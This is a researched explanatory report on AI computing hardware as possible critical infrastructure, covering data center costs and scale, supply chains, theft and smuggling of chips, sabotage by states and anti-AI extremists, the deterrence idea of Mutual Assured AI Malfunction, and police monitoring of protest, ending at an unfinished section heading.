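# AI computing hardware as critical infrastructure: theft, tampering, sabotage and protection

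## What is AI hardware, and what makes infrastructure critical?

AI hardware is the physical equipment that runs artificial intelligence systems. It consists of the chips that do the arithmetic and the servers, networks, power supplies and cooling that keep them working. It is expensive, a handful of companies control the hardest steps in making it, and much of it is housed at fewer than a hundred large sites. Thieves can steal it, smugglers can carry it past export controls, and hostile states can tamper with or destroy it. Governments have therefore begun to ask whether it is, like power grids and water systems, infrastructure that a country cannot do without.

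### From chip to data center

The basic unit of AI hardware is the accelerator, a chip that does thousands of calculations at once. This suits AI models, which require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done independently. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and China's Huawei (Ascend) design their own. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100, which analysts still use as the benchmark for other chips, at $26,000. For the newer B300, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range of $38,000 to $49,000. One B300 reportedly draws about 1.4 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hair dryer.

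An accelerator needs other hardware to do useful work. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server, for example, holds eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, network cards and up to twelve power supplies. With all twelve power supplies, it weighs 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts. It also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators control the server remotely. The controller still runs when fewer than three power supplies work, although the server cannot start. Because the controller has its own firmware (low-level software that runs beneath the operating system), anyone who takes it over can get into the server in a way the operating system may never detect.

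Most of Nvidia's newer chips go into racks of 72, for which published prices vary. Epoch AI's page cites a report that Apple paid $3.7 to $4 million for a rack of B300s. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investor's analysis that draws on purchase orders from August 2026, puts the price at about $5 million. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* said $6 to $6.5 million, and $5 to $7 million for the next generation. Nvidia has never confirmed a list price, so an outsider's best estimate is probably $5 million, give or take a third.

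Such a rack needs about 140 kilowatts. According to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), racks above 100 kilowatts require liquid cooling, which older data centers often lack and cannot easily add.

A cluster is many accelerators linked by a fast network so that they can work on one task, whereas a data center is a physical site. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run specialized AI hardware. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometers apart. They may not share a network, and the operator may divide the machines among many customers.

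The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, shows how the steps fit together. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the entry for November 1 adds 100,800 B300 chips, 206 megawatts and $7.8 billion to the site's totals. That is equivalent to 1,400 racks of about 147 kilowatts each. The match with the 140-kilowatt rack may not be independent confirmation, because Epoch often calculates a site's power by multiplying its number of chips by the power their servers draw per chip. The cost is about $77,000 per accelerator, of which little more than half is for the chip and the rest is for servers, networking, buildings, power and cooling. For a generic one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion in up-front spending and $0.9 billion a year in running costs.

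Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, published estimates for eleven named sites in June 2026. Their chip, power and cost figures come from Epoch's early 2026 data, and the sites have grown a good deal since. Both they and Epoch measure compute, the amount of calculation a site can deliver, by the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Site | Clancy and Naugle, early 2026 data | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
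|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 281,000 H100s; 279 MW | 1,475,000 H100s; 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 472,000 H100s; 751 MW | 818,000 H100s; 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 255,000 H100s; 295 MW | 1,019,000 H100s; 824 MW |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio (Meta) | 476,000 H100s; 614 MW | 770,000 H100s; 676 MW |
| Fairwater, near Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 437,000 H100s; 506 MW | 769,000 H100s; 636 MW |

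These numbers are Epoch's estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, not disclosed specifications. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That ranking, dated November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. The megawatt figures are what the computing equipment could draw at full capacity. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, while average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

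The water figures in *AI Sovereignty* need a correction. The paper gives New Carlisle's water use as 458,110 liters without a unit of time, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* repeated the number that way. The paper multiplied 751,000 kilowatts by 0.61 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the result is in liters per hour, or about 11 million liters a day at full load. The 0.61 figure is an average for AI data centers in general, and New Carlisle's actual consumption may be quite different.

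The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list have 15.7 gigawatts of computing capacity, or 20.4 gigawatts including overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put those sites' share of the world's AI compute at 44 percent.

### The supply chain

A chip is designed, fabricated, packaged with memory, assembled into a server, shipped and installed in one of these buildings. It then runs for some years until its owner disposes of it.

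Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from sales that Nvidia's chips accounted for about four-fifths of all spending on accelerators in the last quarter of 2025. That somewhat overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, since Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to cost. Google designs its TPU with Broadcom, which handles the physical layout and places the manufacturing orders.

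Both companies order from the same manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Fabrication is the step that worries governments most, because so much of the world's advanced capacity is on one island that China claims. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

Packaging plants mount high-bandwidth memory chips beside the processor in a single unit. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that it accounted for 63 percent of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

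Server assembly has more competitors, including Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia intends to ship finished trays that could make up about 90 percent of a server's cost, which would leave the assemblers little to do beyond fitting them into racks. The servers then pass through resellers, freight companies, warehouses and installation crews, so far more people handle the hardware than at the earlier steps. A chip's working life is probably three to six years, after which it may go to a second owner or a recycler.

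A data center's supply chain includes not only chips but also cooling controllers, power distribution units, fire suppression and building management systems. The industry calls the computers that control such equipment operational technology. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington policy group, says these parts come from a small set of vendors whose own suppliers are hard to trace. It also says American companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and, more recently, liquid-cooling parts from Chinese manufacturers.

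### Training, inference and ordinary cloud computing

Two data centers that look alike from the air may do quite different work, and losing them would hurt different people.

Training produces a model by running thousands of accelerators on one job for weeks. *AI Sovereignty* gives training durations for 13 notable models of 2025, with a median of 1,572 hours, or a little over nine weeks. Developers save copies of the half-finished model, so in a short interruption they lose only the work since the last copy. Destroying the cluster would do more damage, because replacing it could take a long time. But the first effect would be to delay the next model, and the public would go on using the current ones.

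Inference means running the finished model for its users. If an inference cluster fails, everyone who relies on it notices within seconds, but the operator can send requests to another site that has the model and spare accelerators. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that operators like to put inference near users because response speed matters. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power.

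Ordinary cloud computing stores data such as company records and runs websites and payment systems, mostly on conventional processors. Its failure can stop a bank or an airline that uses no AI. The best-known attack so far, the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026, hit facilities of Amazon's general cloud business in the Gulf. The resulting failures are good evidence of what happens when a cloud region goes down, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a training cluster were lost.

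Training and inference are hard to separate in practice because the same accelerators can usually do either. Clancy and Naugle report that training recently took nearly 70 percent of AI data center capacity, and they expect inference to overtake it over the next five to ten years. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, but also a study by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. An outsider who knows only a site's size in megawatts can't tell whether shutting it down would interrupt training, inference or both.

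### Theft, diversion, subversion and sabotage

Theft here means taking hardware from its owner without consent, as when a gang empties a warehouse of new servers. Writers on AI security often use the word for copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An H100 is small enough to carry off, but Brookings judges the dinner-plate-sized chips made by the American firm Cerebras to be much harder to steal.

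Diversion, or smuggling, means sending lawfully bought hardware to a buyer or country that export rules forbid. A trading company might order servers for an office in a permitted country and then ship them to a forbidden one. The manufacturer is paid and the machines work, so the harm is to the government whose rules the buyer evaded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats this as a problem of "compute security", meaning reliably knowing where high-end chips are and keeping them from rogue actors.

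Subversion means secretly changing hardware, or its built-in software, to serve an attacker. For example, someone at a supplier could alter the firmware of a management controller before the server ships, leaving a hidden login for later use. A hardware trojan is a change to a chip's circuits, usually dormant until something triggers it. The American Security Project presents implants in Chinese-made components as a risk but describes no actual case. Subversion is the hardest of these attacks for an owner to notice because the machine keeps working.

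Sabotage means damaging or disabling hardware, or something it depends on. It can be open, such as a drone strike, or covert. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a range from secret operations that degrade training runs to physical destruction. When a training run keeps failing, the cause may be sabotage or a bug, and the owner could take weeks to find out which.

One attack can belong to more than one category. An attacker who installs altered firmware on a server commits subversion, and also commits sabotage if they later use it to shut the server down. The categories are still useful because they call for different defenses; a fence, for example, doesn't stop a customer from lying about where the servers are going.

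### What makes infrastructure critical

Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. Almost every list includes electricity, drinking water, telecommunications and hospitals. In many countries, critical infrastructure is also a legal status that carries duties. The American scheme does not give data centers a sector of their own. The general idea is older and looser than any statute, and depends on what happens when a system stops working.

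Whether infrastructure is critical depends partly on how much harm its failure would cause, including harm to other systems that rely on it. The American Security Project says that 60 percent of US critical-infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but this figure doesn't measure how many would have to stop work without it. Losing AI would matter much less to an operator that uses it to draft reports than to one that uses it to balance a grid.

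Losses differ in how quickly they cause harm. A hospital that loses power can run on its generators only until the fuel runs out, whereas the loss of a research laboratory may not affect a country for years, even if the eventual harm is very large.

Whether infrastructure is critical depends partly on how easily it can be replaced. This is better judged for the service than for the building, since one data center may be dispensable even when the whole group is not. Users who lose access to one data center can move to another only if there is spare capacity. The American Security Project argues that demand for AI compute currently exceeds supply, so these users may have nowhere to go. It says full protection against failure requires duplicating everything, including the AI hardware. At Abilene's prices, that would cost another $31 billion.

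Restoration time depends on the type of damage. Equipment that lost power can be restarted, but equipment that has burned must be replaced, which depends on the supply chain as well as on money. Restoration time also has to be considered together with reserves and substitutes, because harm begins when reserves run out and ends when a substitute or a repair arrives. A system that takes a year to rebuild may therefore not be critical if users can switch to another in an afternoon. Without a substitute, even a repair of a few days can be too slow, as it would be for a city's drinking water.

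## Why would anyone steal, sabotage or tamper with it?

Thieves want working AI hardware that is easy to sell, and buyers shut out by export rules also want hardware that works. Hostile states and violent opponents of AI usually want to stop the owner from using the hardware, so they look for equipment whose loss would hurt the owner. Insiders may want to steal hardware or to disable it.

### Thieves and barred buyers

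A thief wants money and need not care about AI. At Epoch AI's prices, the accelerators in one DGX B300 server are worth at least $300,000. Such a server is probably easiest to steal from a truck or warehouse, before it is in use. The main difficulty is selling it, because few buyers can supply the power and cooling it needs, and those who can will usually want to know where it came from.

Theft transfers chips to someone else without reducing the world's compute. The owner loses money and has to wait for replacements. The wider harm depends on who gets the chips, and the most eager buyers are probably those who can't buy them legally.

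A barred buyer might be an AI company in a restricted country or a sanctioned government. It gains compute that it would otherwise have to get from domestic chips, such as Huawei's. It seldom needs to break into a building, since it can have a trading company place the order. But every reseller and shipper adds to the price and the risk of exposure, and the buyer can't openly ask the manufacturer for help when a server fails. As domestic chips improve, the buyer has less reason to take the risk.

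Hendrycks and colleagues worry particularly about smuggling to terrorists and small pariah states. They would need far fewer chips than a great power, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. A shipment too small to affect the rivalry between the United States and China could still be dangerous.

### Hostile states, in war and in peacetime

According to Brookings, a state may attack data centers to disrupt a rival's economy, signal political intent or inflict losses. An attack can serve these aims even if the target doesn't run AI, and the Iranian strikes of March 2026 hit a general cloud business. Brookings also judges that data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable.

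A state at war has already accepted much of the risk of retaliation. The remaining obstacles to attacking an enemy's data centers are mostly practical, such as the range of its weapons, the enemy's air defenses and the exposure of its own data centers. It may also hesitate to draw in another country, as it might by striking an American-owned site in the Gulf. The military gain may be small, especially if the site was training a model that the enemy could not yet use.

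In peacetime, a rival has to act secretly to do damage without starting a war. It can spy, recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery, or make a training run fail in a way that looks like a bug. Successful operations leave little public evidence, so nobody outside the intelligence services can say how common they are.

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged a Russian man with spying on employees of a Palo Alto technology and defense company that allegedly supplied Ukraine. The case concerns people rather than hardware, but it gives some idea of the methods. The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026) reports the prosecutors' account that his contacts sent him instructions and money through Telegram, told him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop, and had him place his own laptop near the company to reach its networks. He also allegedly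 followed an employee's car for 30 miles until she called the police. No court has yet tested the charges. If they are true, a state can get an agent close to such a company quite cheaply, though the agent may be careless.

A rival might also try to stop data centers from being built. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* claims that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have aggressively amplified American opposition to data centers. Heritage is a conservative advocacy group that wants policymakers to counter such messages. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's mind, and residents have their own reasons to object, such as higher electricity bills.

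### Why deny a rival its compute?

The strategic argument for attacking AI hardware is that a state gains by keeping chips from a rival or disabling them, because more compute produces better AI, the chips that supply it are scarce, and better AI may decide military and economic contests. Export controls rest on the same reasoning, though they are lawful and much less dangerous.

The link between compute and progress is fairly strong. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the compute used to create AI models has grown exponentially for decades. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year. A country with a quarter of its rival's compute could then match any particular result two years later, but by then the rival, using the same methods on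 four times the hardware, would have better results. Efficiency gains therefore make denying a country compute less effective at keeping it from a fixed capability, such as help with designing a weapon, but they do much less to weaken denial as a way to stay ahead.

Advanced chips are currently scarce because so few companies can make them, but the stock is growing so quickly that a loss soon matters less. The five large sites compared in the previous section held the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s in Epoch AI's early 2026 data and 4.9 million in November. Chips also age, so the benefit of stealing them or denying them to a rival shrinks with time. But if two states are in a close race and expect a decisive breakthrough within a year, a six-month delay could matter more than anything that happens later.

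Whether AI will decide such contests is much less certain. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, so a country's economic power would depend on how many chips it had to run them. They also imagine "superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, or a way to find nuclear submarines, which would undermine nuclear deterrence. These are conjectures, which they mostly hedge with "may" and "could".

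The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data center construction a national security imperative. A rival government that believes the declaration has a reason to treat data centers as strategic targets, even if it is unsure what AI will be able to do.

The last difficulty is that compute is spread over many sites. Each site on Epoch AI's list has less than a tenth of the list's total capacity, and much of the world's AI compute is at sites not on the list. Training is harder to divide than inference, because the accelerators must constantly exchange results and the links between distant sites are slower than the network within a cluster. Still, a developer that accepts slower training can split it across sites, which makes each one less worth attacking. An attack on one site might delay one model by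 months, but it would not deprive a large country of compute in general.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could nevertheless keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return.

In this argument, a state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Losing control of the system would endanger every country, while keeping control might let the state dominate its rivals. The rivals can accept neither outcome, so they will disable the project before it is finished, which they can do because sabotaging it is easier than protecting it. The first state can foresee this, so it has little reason to race. Proponents claim that the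 AI superpowers are already in this situation, and that states only need to recognize it, not negotiate lengthy treaties.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage of training runs, then overt cyberattacks. Next come physical strikes on data centers or their power plants, which they consider probably unnecessary. The most severe actions are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

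MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, based on an estimate of what the project is for and how far along it is. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to advanced AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that the standoff is stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's projects. States can probably do both today, when training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this may not last. AI companies would also need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and interfere.

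Hendrycks and his co-authors had already answered part of this. They think spying on most AI companies is easy, and that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complies with agreed limits, without revealing secrets. But spying stays easy only if companies remain careless, and carelessness is a poor basis for a lasting arrangement, particularly as it also helps thieves.

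Escalation is the other main worry. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in a world of mutual sabotage as high, the same rating they give to an American national project to dominate AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, because threats of sabotage would slow development. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments spell out the steps of escalation beforehand, prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

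Two of their recommendations are hard to reconcile. They want every act of sabotage to be impossible to misread, but they also recommend cyberattacks because some leave few visible signs and training runs often go wrong anyway. Sabotage doesn't deter anyone if the victim thinks it was a bug, and a government that has been told to expect sabotage may take an ordinary failure for an attack.

A state could also try to protect its hardware by burying it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, later expansion would be prohibitively expensive, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. The authors would like states to agree not to fortify data centers at all,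 as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses.

This is a reasonable answer to states burying their data centers, but a weaker answer to states dispersing them. Attacks on many data centers are at the top of the paper's escalation ladder, so if a state spreads its training over enough sites, its rivals must choose between causing a minor disruption and starting something close to war.

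The historical record is mixed. The authors cite Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, as a model for covert sabotage. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government can consider a rival's breakthrough intolerable in advance and still accept it when it happens. MAIM probably explains well why a state would want to sabotage a rival's AI project, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect that nobody will start such a project.

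### Violent opponents and insiders

Violent opponents of AI are much weaker than states, but they can act without a government's fear of retaliation. Some object to a data center's use of water and electricity, some fear for their jobs or oppose state surveillance, and some believe advanced AI will cause human extinction. *Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that when AI causes harm, often no one is clearly responsible for the decision, so people may turn their anger on whoever or whatever is visible. The article bases this theory on historical comparisons and does not predict how much violence there will be.

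Two attacks in April 2026 drew wide attention to the subject. On April 6, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Investigators found writings in which he warned that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported in October that the Altman suspect had pleaded not guilty and that there was no record of an arrest in the Indianapolis shooting.

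Exame was summarizing a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its researchers classed both attacks, which killed nobody, as terrorism. They concluded that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism in the United States, but found no coordinated campaign and no links between the attackers.

Both attackers targeted people, but another case came closer to the hardware. On June 21, 2026, police say, a 23-year-old man broke into an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that serves data centers. According to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026), he burned himself while trying to install an explosive device and called 911. The damage came to $150,000, and his trial is due to start in March. KJZZ gives no motive, so it is too early to count this as an attack on AI.

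Europe has had more experience of organized sabotage. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes anti-technology extremism as old but more visible after a series of attacks in Europe and North America. *Beyond Misuse* cites the German group Vulkangruppe, which sabotaged the power supply to Tesla's factory near Berlin in 2024, stopping production and leading to the evacuation of 12,000 workers. A small group can evidently cause disproportionate losses, but the factory, like the substation in Mesa, could be repaired, and the attack had little effect on the industry.

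*Beyond Misuse* also warns that as executives and company campuses become harder to attack, violence may shift to researchers, local officials and outlying equipment. The councilman in Indianapolis had far less protection than the head of OpenAI.

Ordinary politics is also a much more effective way to oppose data centers than sabotage. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, cites a count of 75 major projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled amid organized local opposition in the first three months of 2026, far more than any saboteur has disrupted.

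Insiders can do more than any outsider with the same resources, because they already have a badge and a password. *Beyond Misuse* distinguishes workers whom automation has displaced or devalued from AI researchers who come to think the work is wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors add employees whom a foreign state has planted or blackmailed. An insider may want revenge, money, a clear conscience or an end to the blackmail. Most hold back because they have careers to lose and because investigators will start with the short list of people who had access. These risks are less of a deterrent to someone who acts on principle and expects to be caught.

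### Threat reports and lawful protest

American police agencies have begun to watch for such attacks, and in doing so have collected a lot of material about people who only dislike data centers. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* describes the reports as evidence that agencies are turning their attention to "anti-technology extremists".

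The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center reported that anti-government extremists had done "pre-operational planning" against data centers and other infrastructure, according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track Anti-Tech Extremism as AI Backlash Grows*. Other warnings are closer to speculation. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of anti-tech extremists* quotes a New York office's prediction that AI could within five years fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence. Tom's Hardware objects that the agencies seem to group different ideologies, ordinary concerns and online trolling together. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

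In December 2025, analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside Philadelphia's police department, wrote in a bulletin that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centers in the region. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in The Intercept, in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The analysts cited posts about burning down data centers, but also a Facebook meme and references to the fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, although the First Amendment protects speech and protest. They acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack any data center in the area.

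The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) adds that the analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat. A police spokesman told the newspaper that such reports are meant to raise awareness and don't treat lawful speech as criminal. That assurance is less persuasive because the analysts included protest in their list of indicators. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, called the bulletin an attempt to "demonize community opposition".

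Few opponents of data centers seem to be violent, judging by the best available numbers. For *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), analysts at The Soufan Center, a security research organization, collected posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly from X and Reddit. They found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the opposition they recorded. Most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, and vaguer ones tended not to name a particular place or person. The analysts also cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Because opposition is so common, it is not much use for identifying the few people who are dangerous.

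Some of the hostility to data centers is serious. The Soufan Center reports that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned in May 2026, citing death threats, while a disputed data center was under construction. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

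Critics fear that greater legal protection for data centers would expand surveillance. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) writes that designating AI as critical infrastructure would let companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. His claim that this would serve largely to monitor critics relies partly on unnamed sources. Supporters argue for the designation on the grounds that so many other critical sectors now use AI.

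The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action, which is a more useful test than hostility to AI. If the charges are true, the man in Mesa met most of these conditions, while someone who makes a *Dune* joke meets none. Distinguishing threats from mere hostility matters for security as well as constitutional reasons. *Beyond Misuse* argues that grievances have historically turned violent when people saw real harm and believed they had no lawful way to stop it, so police who treat opposition to AI as extremism may contribute to violence.

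## How are AI chips stolen or smuggled?

Thieves mostly steal AI hardware from trucks, while smugglers buy it and lie about where it is going. Smuggling appears to move far more hardware than theft. Most thefts reported in any detail are worth tens of millions of dollars at most, while a single US indictment concerns purchases of $2.5 billion.

### Cargo theft in numbers

CargoNet, a business of the data company Verisk, collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) records 3,594 incidents for the year, almost the same as in 2024. But estimated losses rose by 60 percent, to nearly $725 million. The average theft was worth $273,990, which Verisk evidently calculated by dividing the losses by the 2,646 confirmed thefts, not by all the incidents.

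*Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists 3,854 incidents for 2024, while Verisk lists 3,607. The higher figure makes crime appear to have fallen in 2025. Verisk's figure is better for comparing the two years because it includes only reports received by the same date in January.

In 2026 the number of incidents fell while losses rose. Truck News' *CargoNet observes thefts declining in Q1, but it's not the full story* reports 767 incidents and $131.6 million in losses for the first quarter. For the second quarter, FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet releases Q2 cargo theft report to highlight rising financial losses* reports 677 incidents, $304.6 million in losses and an average loss of $564,009. By the end of September the year's losses had reached $718.9 million, according to Land Line's *Don't be a turkey*, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The average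 loss over those nine months was $448,456.

Early totals are usually too low. The first published figures for the three quarters add up to only $666 million, so CargoNet must have added about $50 million in late reports or corrections. A few very large stolen loads can also change a quarter's losses greatly. The third quarter of 2026 had 19 thefts of $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier.

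These figures cover every kind of cargo, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. For example, thieves took food or drink 708 times in 2025. Verisk lists enterprise computing hardware among the top targets of organized gangs, but its published summaries don't include the number of thefts involving that hardware, or accelerators in particular.

Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* gives the best available figure for stolen AI hardware, more than $150 million in 2026. It credits the figure to CargoNet, but the accompanying quotations come from Overhaul, which sells freight security and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It also quotes a claim that single losses "regularly exceed $30 million" and that such thefts happen weekly. That claim and the total can't both be right, since five thefts of that size would account for the whole $150 million. IBTimes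 UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*, which relays reporting by NBC News, puts thefts of data center equipment since June 2026 at more than $100 million. The two totals are at least compatible, and the true figure is probably in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

That sum is large for the trucking industry but very small for the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that November's addition to the Abilene site alone cost $7.8 billion, about fifty times as much. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* cautions that thefts of AI equipment are still a small part of cargo theft, and that they may have increased only because more of this equipment is on the road. Many thefts also go unreported, or police in different places classify them differently.

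### What the thieves have taken

In June 2026, the sheriff's office of Cook County, Illinois, recovered two stolen trailers near Chicago. One, found through a GPS tracker, held about $300,000 worth of copper wire from Pine Hill, Alabama. The other held about $1 million worth of data center equipment from Jacksonville, Florida. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, a truck yard's owner said the same driver had dropped off both trailers, a week apart.

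Neither stolen trailer seems to have contained any accelerators. IBTimes UK describes the million-dollar load as custom-made modular power equipment. Many reports treated the incident as a theft of AI hardware, which is true only in the broad sense.

Much of the other stolen equipment also gives the thief no compute, although data centers need it and its loss can delay an opening. TechSpot lists 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 network switch modules that disappeared in April on the way from Mississippi to Texas. In May, authorities in Southern California announced that they had seized $4 million in allegedly stolen cargo, including data center cooling equipment. In June, the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of server switches made for Meta, worth $550,000.

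Rogelberg reports that in December 2024 thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse, within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Super Micro. If the chips were H100s, at Epoch AI's price of $26,000 each, the thieves took about 270, enough for about 34 servers.

In another case, a man posed as the driver assigned to take a trailer from a shipping company in Salt Lake City to Texas. Techstrong.it, citing the Washington Post, reports that the trailer had held 40 server racks and more than 100,000 memory modules, together worth about $31 million. Police found the trailer abandoned days later. Forty complete racks of Nvidia's newest chips would be worth around $200 million, so these were probably ordinary racks or racks without their accelerators. The memory may have been the main target, since memory chips are scarce and fit many kinds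 of machine.

The California thefts of 2026 have attracted the most attention because the thieves used force. Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former Los Angeles sheriff's detective, told WIRED about two trucks that left Silicon Valley for Southern California, each followed by a private escort car. A driver rear-ended one escort and fled, and another vehicle hit the other escort and spun it around. Nobody was hurt, but both trucks drove on and vanished with their drivers, whom Pachuca suspects of taking part.

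TechSpot notes that WIRED could not verify the incidents because Pachuca withheld identifying details while investigations continued. Two other people in the industry said they had heard of such attacks. A later NBC report, which also quotes Pachuca, describes the theft of a $13 million load of server equipment bound for Fayetteville, Georgia, and a $10 million load of rack components going from California to Texas. These may be the same two thefts, reported with different destinations, or there may have been more than two. NBC adds that the escorts in the Georgia case included off-duty police officers, and that someone had apparently falsified the location signal of the Texas load.

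The Georgia load reportedly weighed hundreds of pounds. An Nvidia DGX server with eight accelerators weighs about 370 pounds, so a load under 1,000 pounds could hold only two of them, worth far less than the reported $13 million. Either the truck carried something worth more per pound, such as loose chips or memory, or one of the reported numbers is wrong.

Thieves rarely use force. In the report that Land Line quotes, deception accounted for 92 percent of thefts of high-value technology. Typically the gang poses as a real trucking company, using a hacked email account or a federal registration number bought from its previous owner, and the shipper hands over the load. Pachuca says the two escort cases also involved recently sold registration numbers.

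IBTimes UK says that nobody has publicly established where any particular stolen shipment went. David Warrick of Overhaul told Fortune that international crime rings send the hardware to countries under American export bans, such as China, Russia and Iran. That would make these thefts the first step in a smuggling operation.

### The Super Micro case

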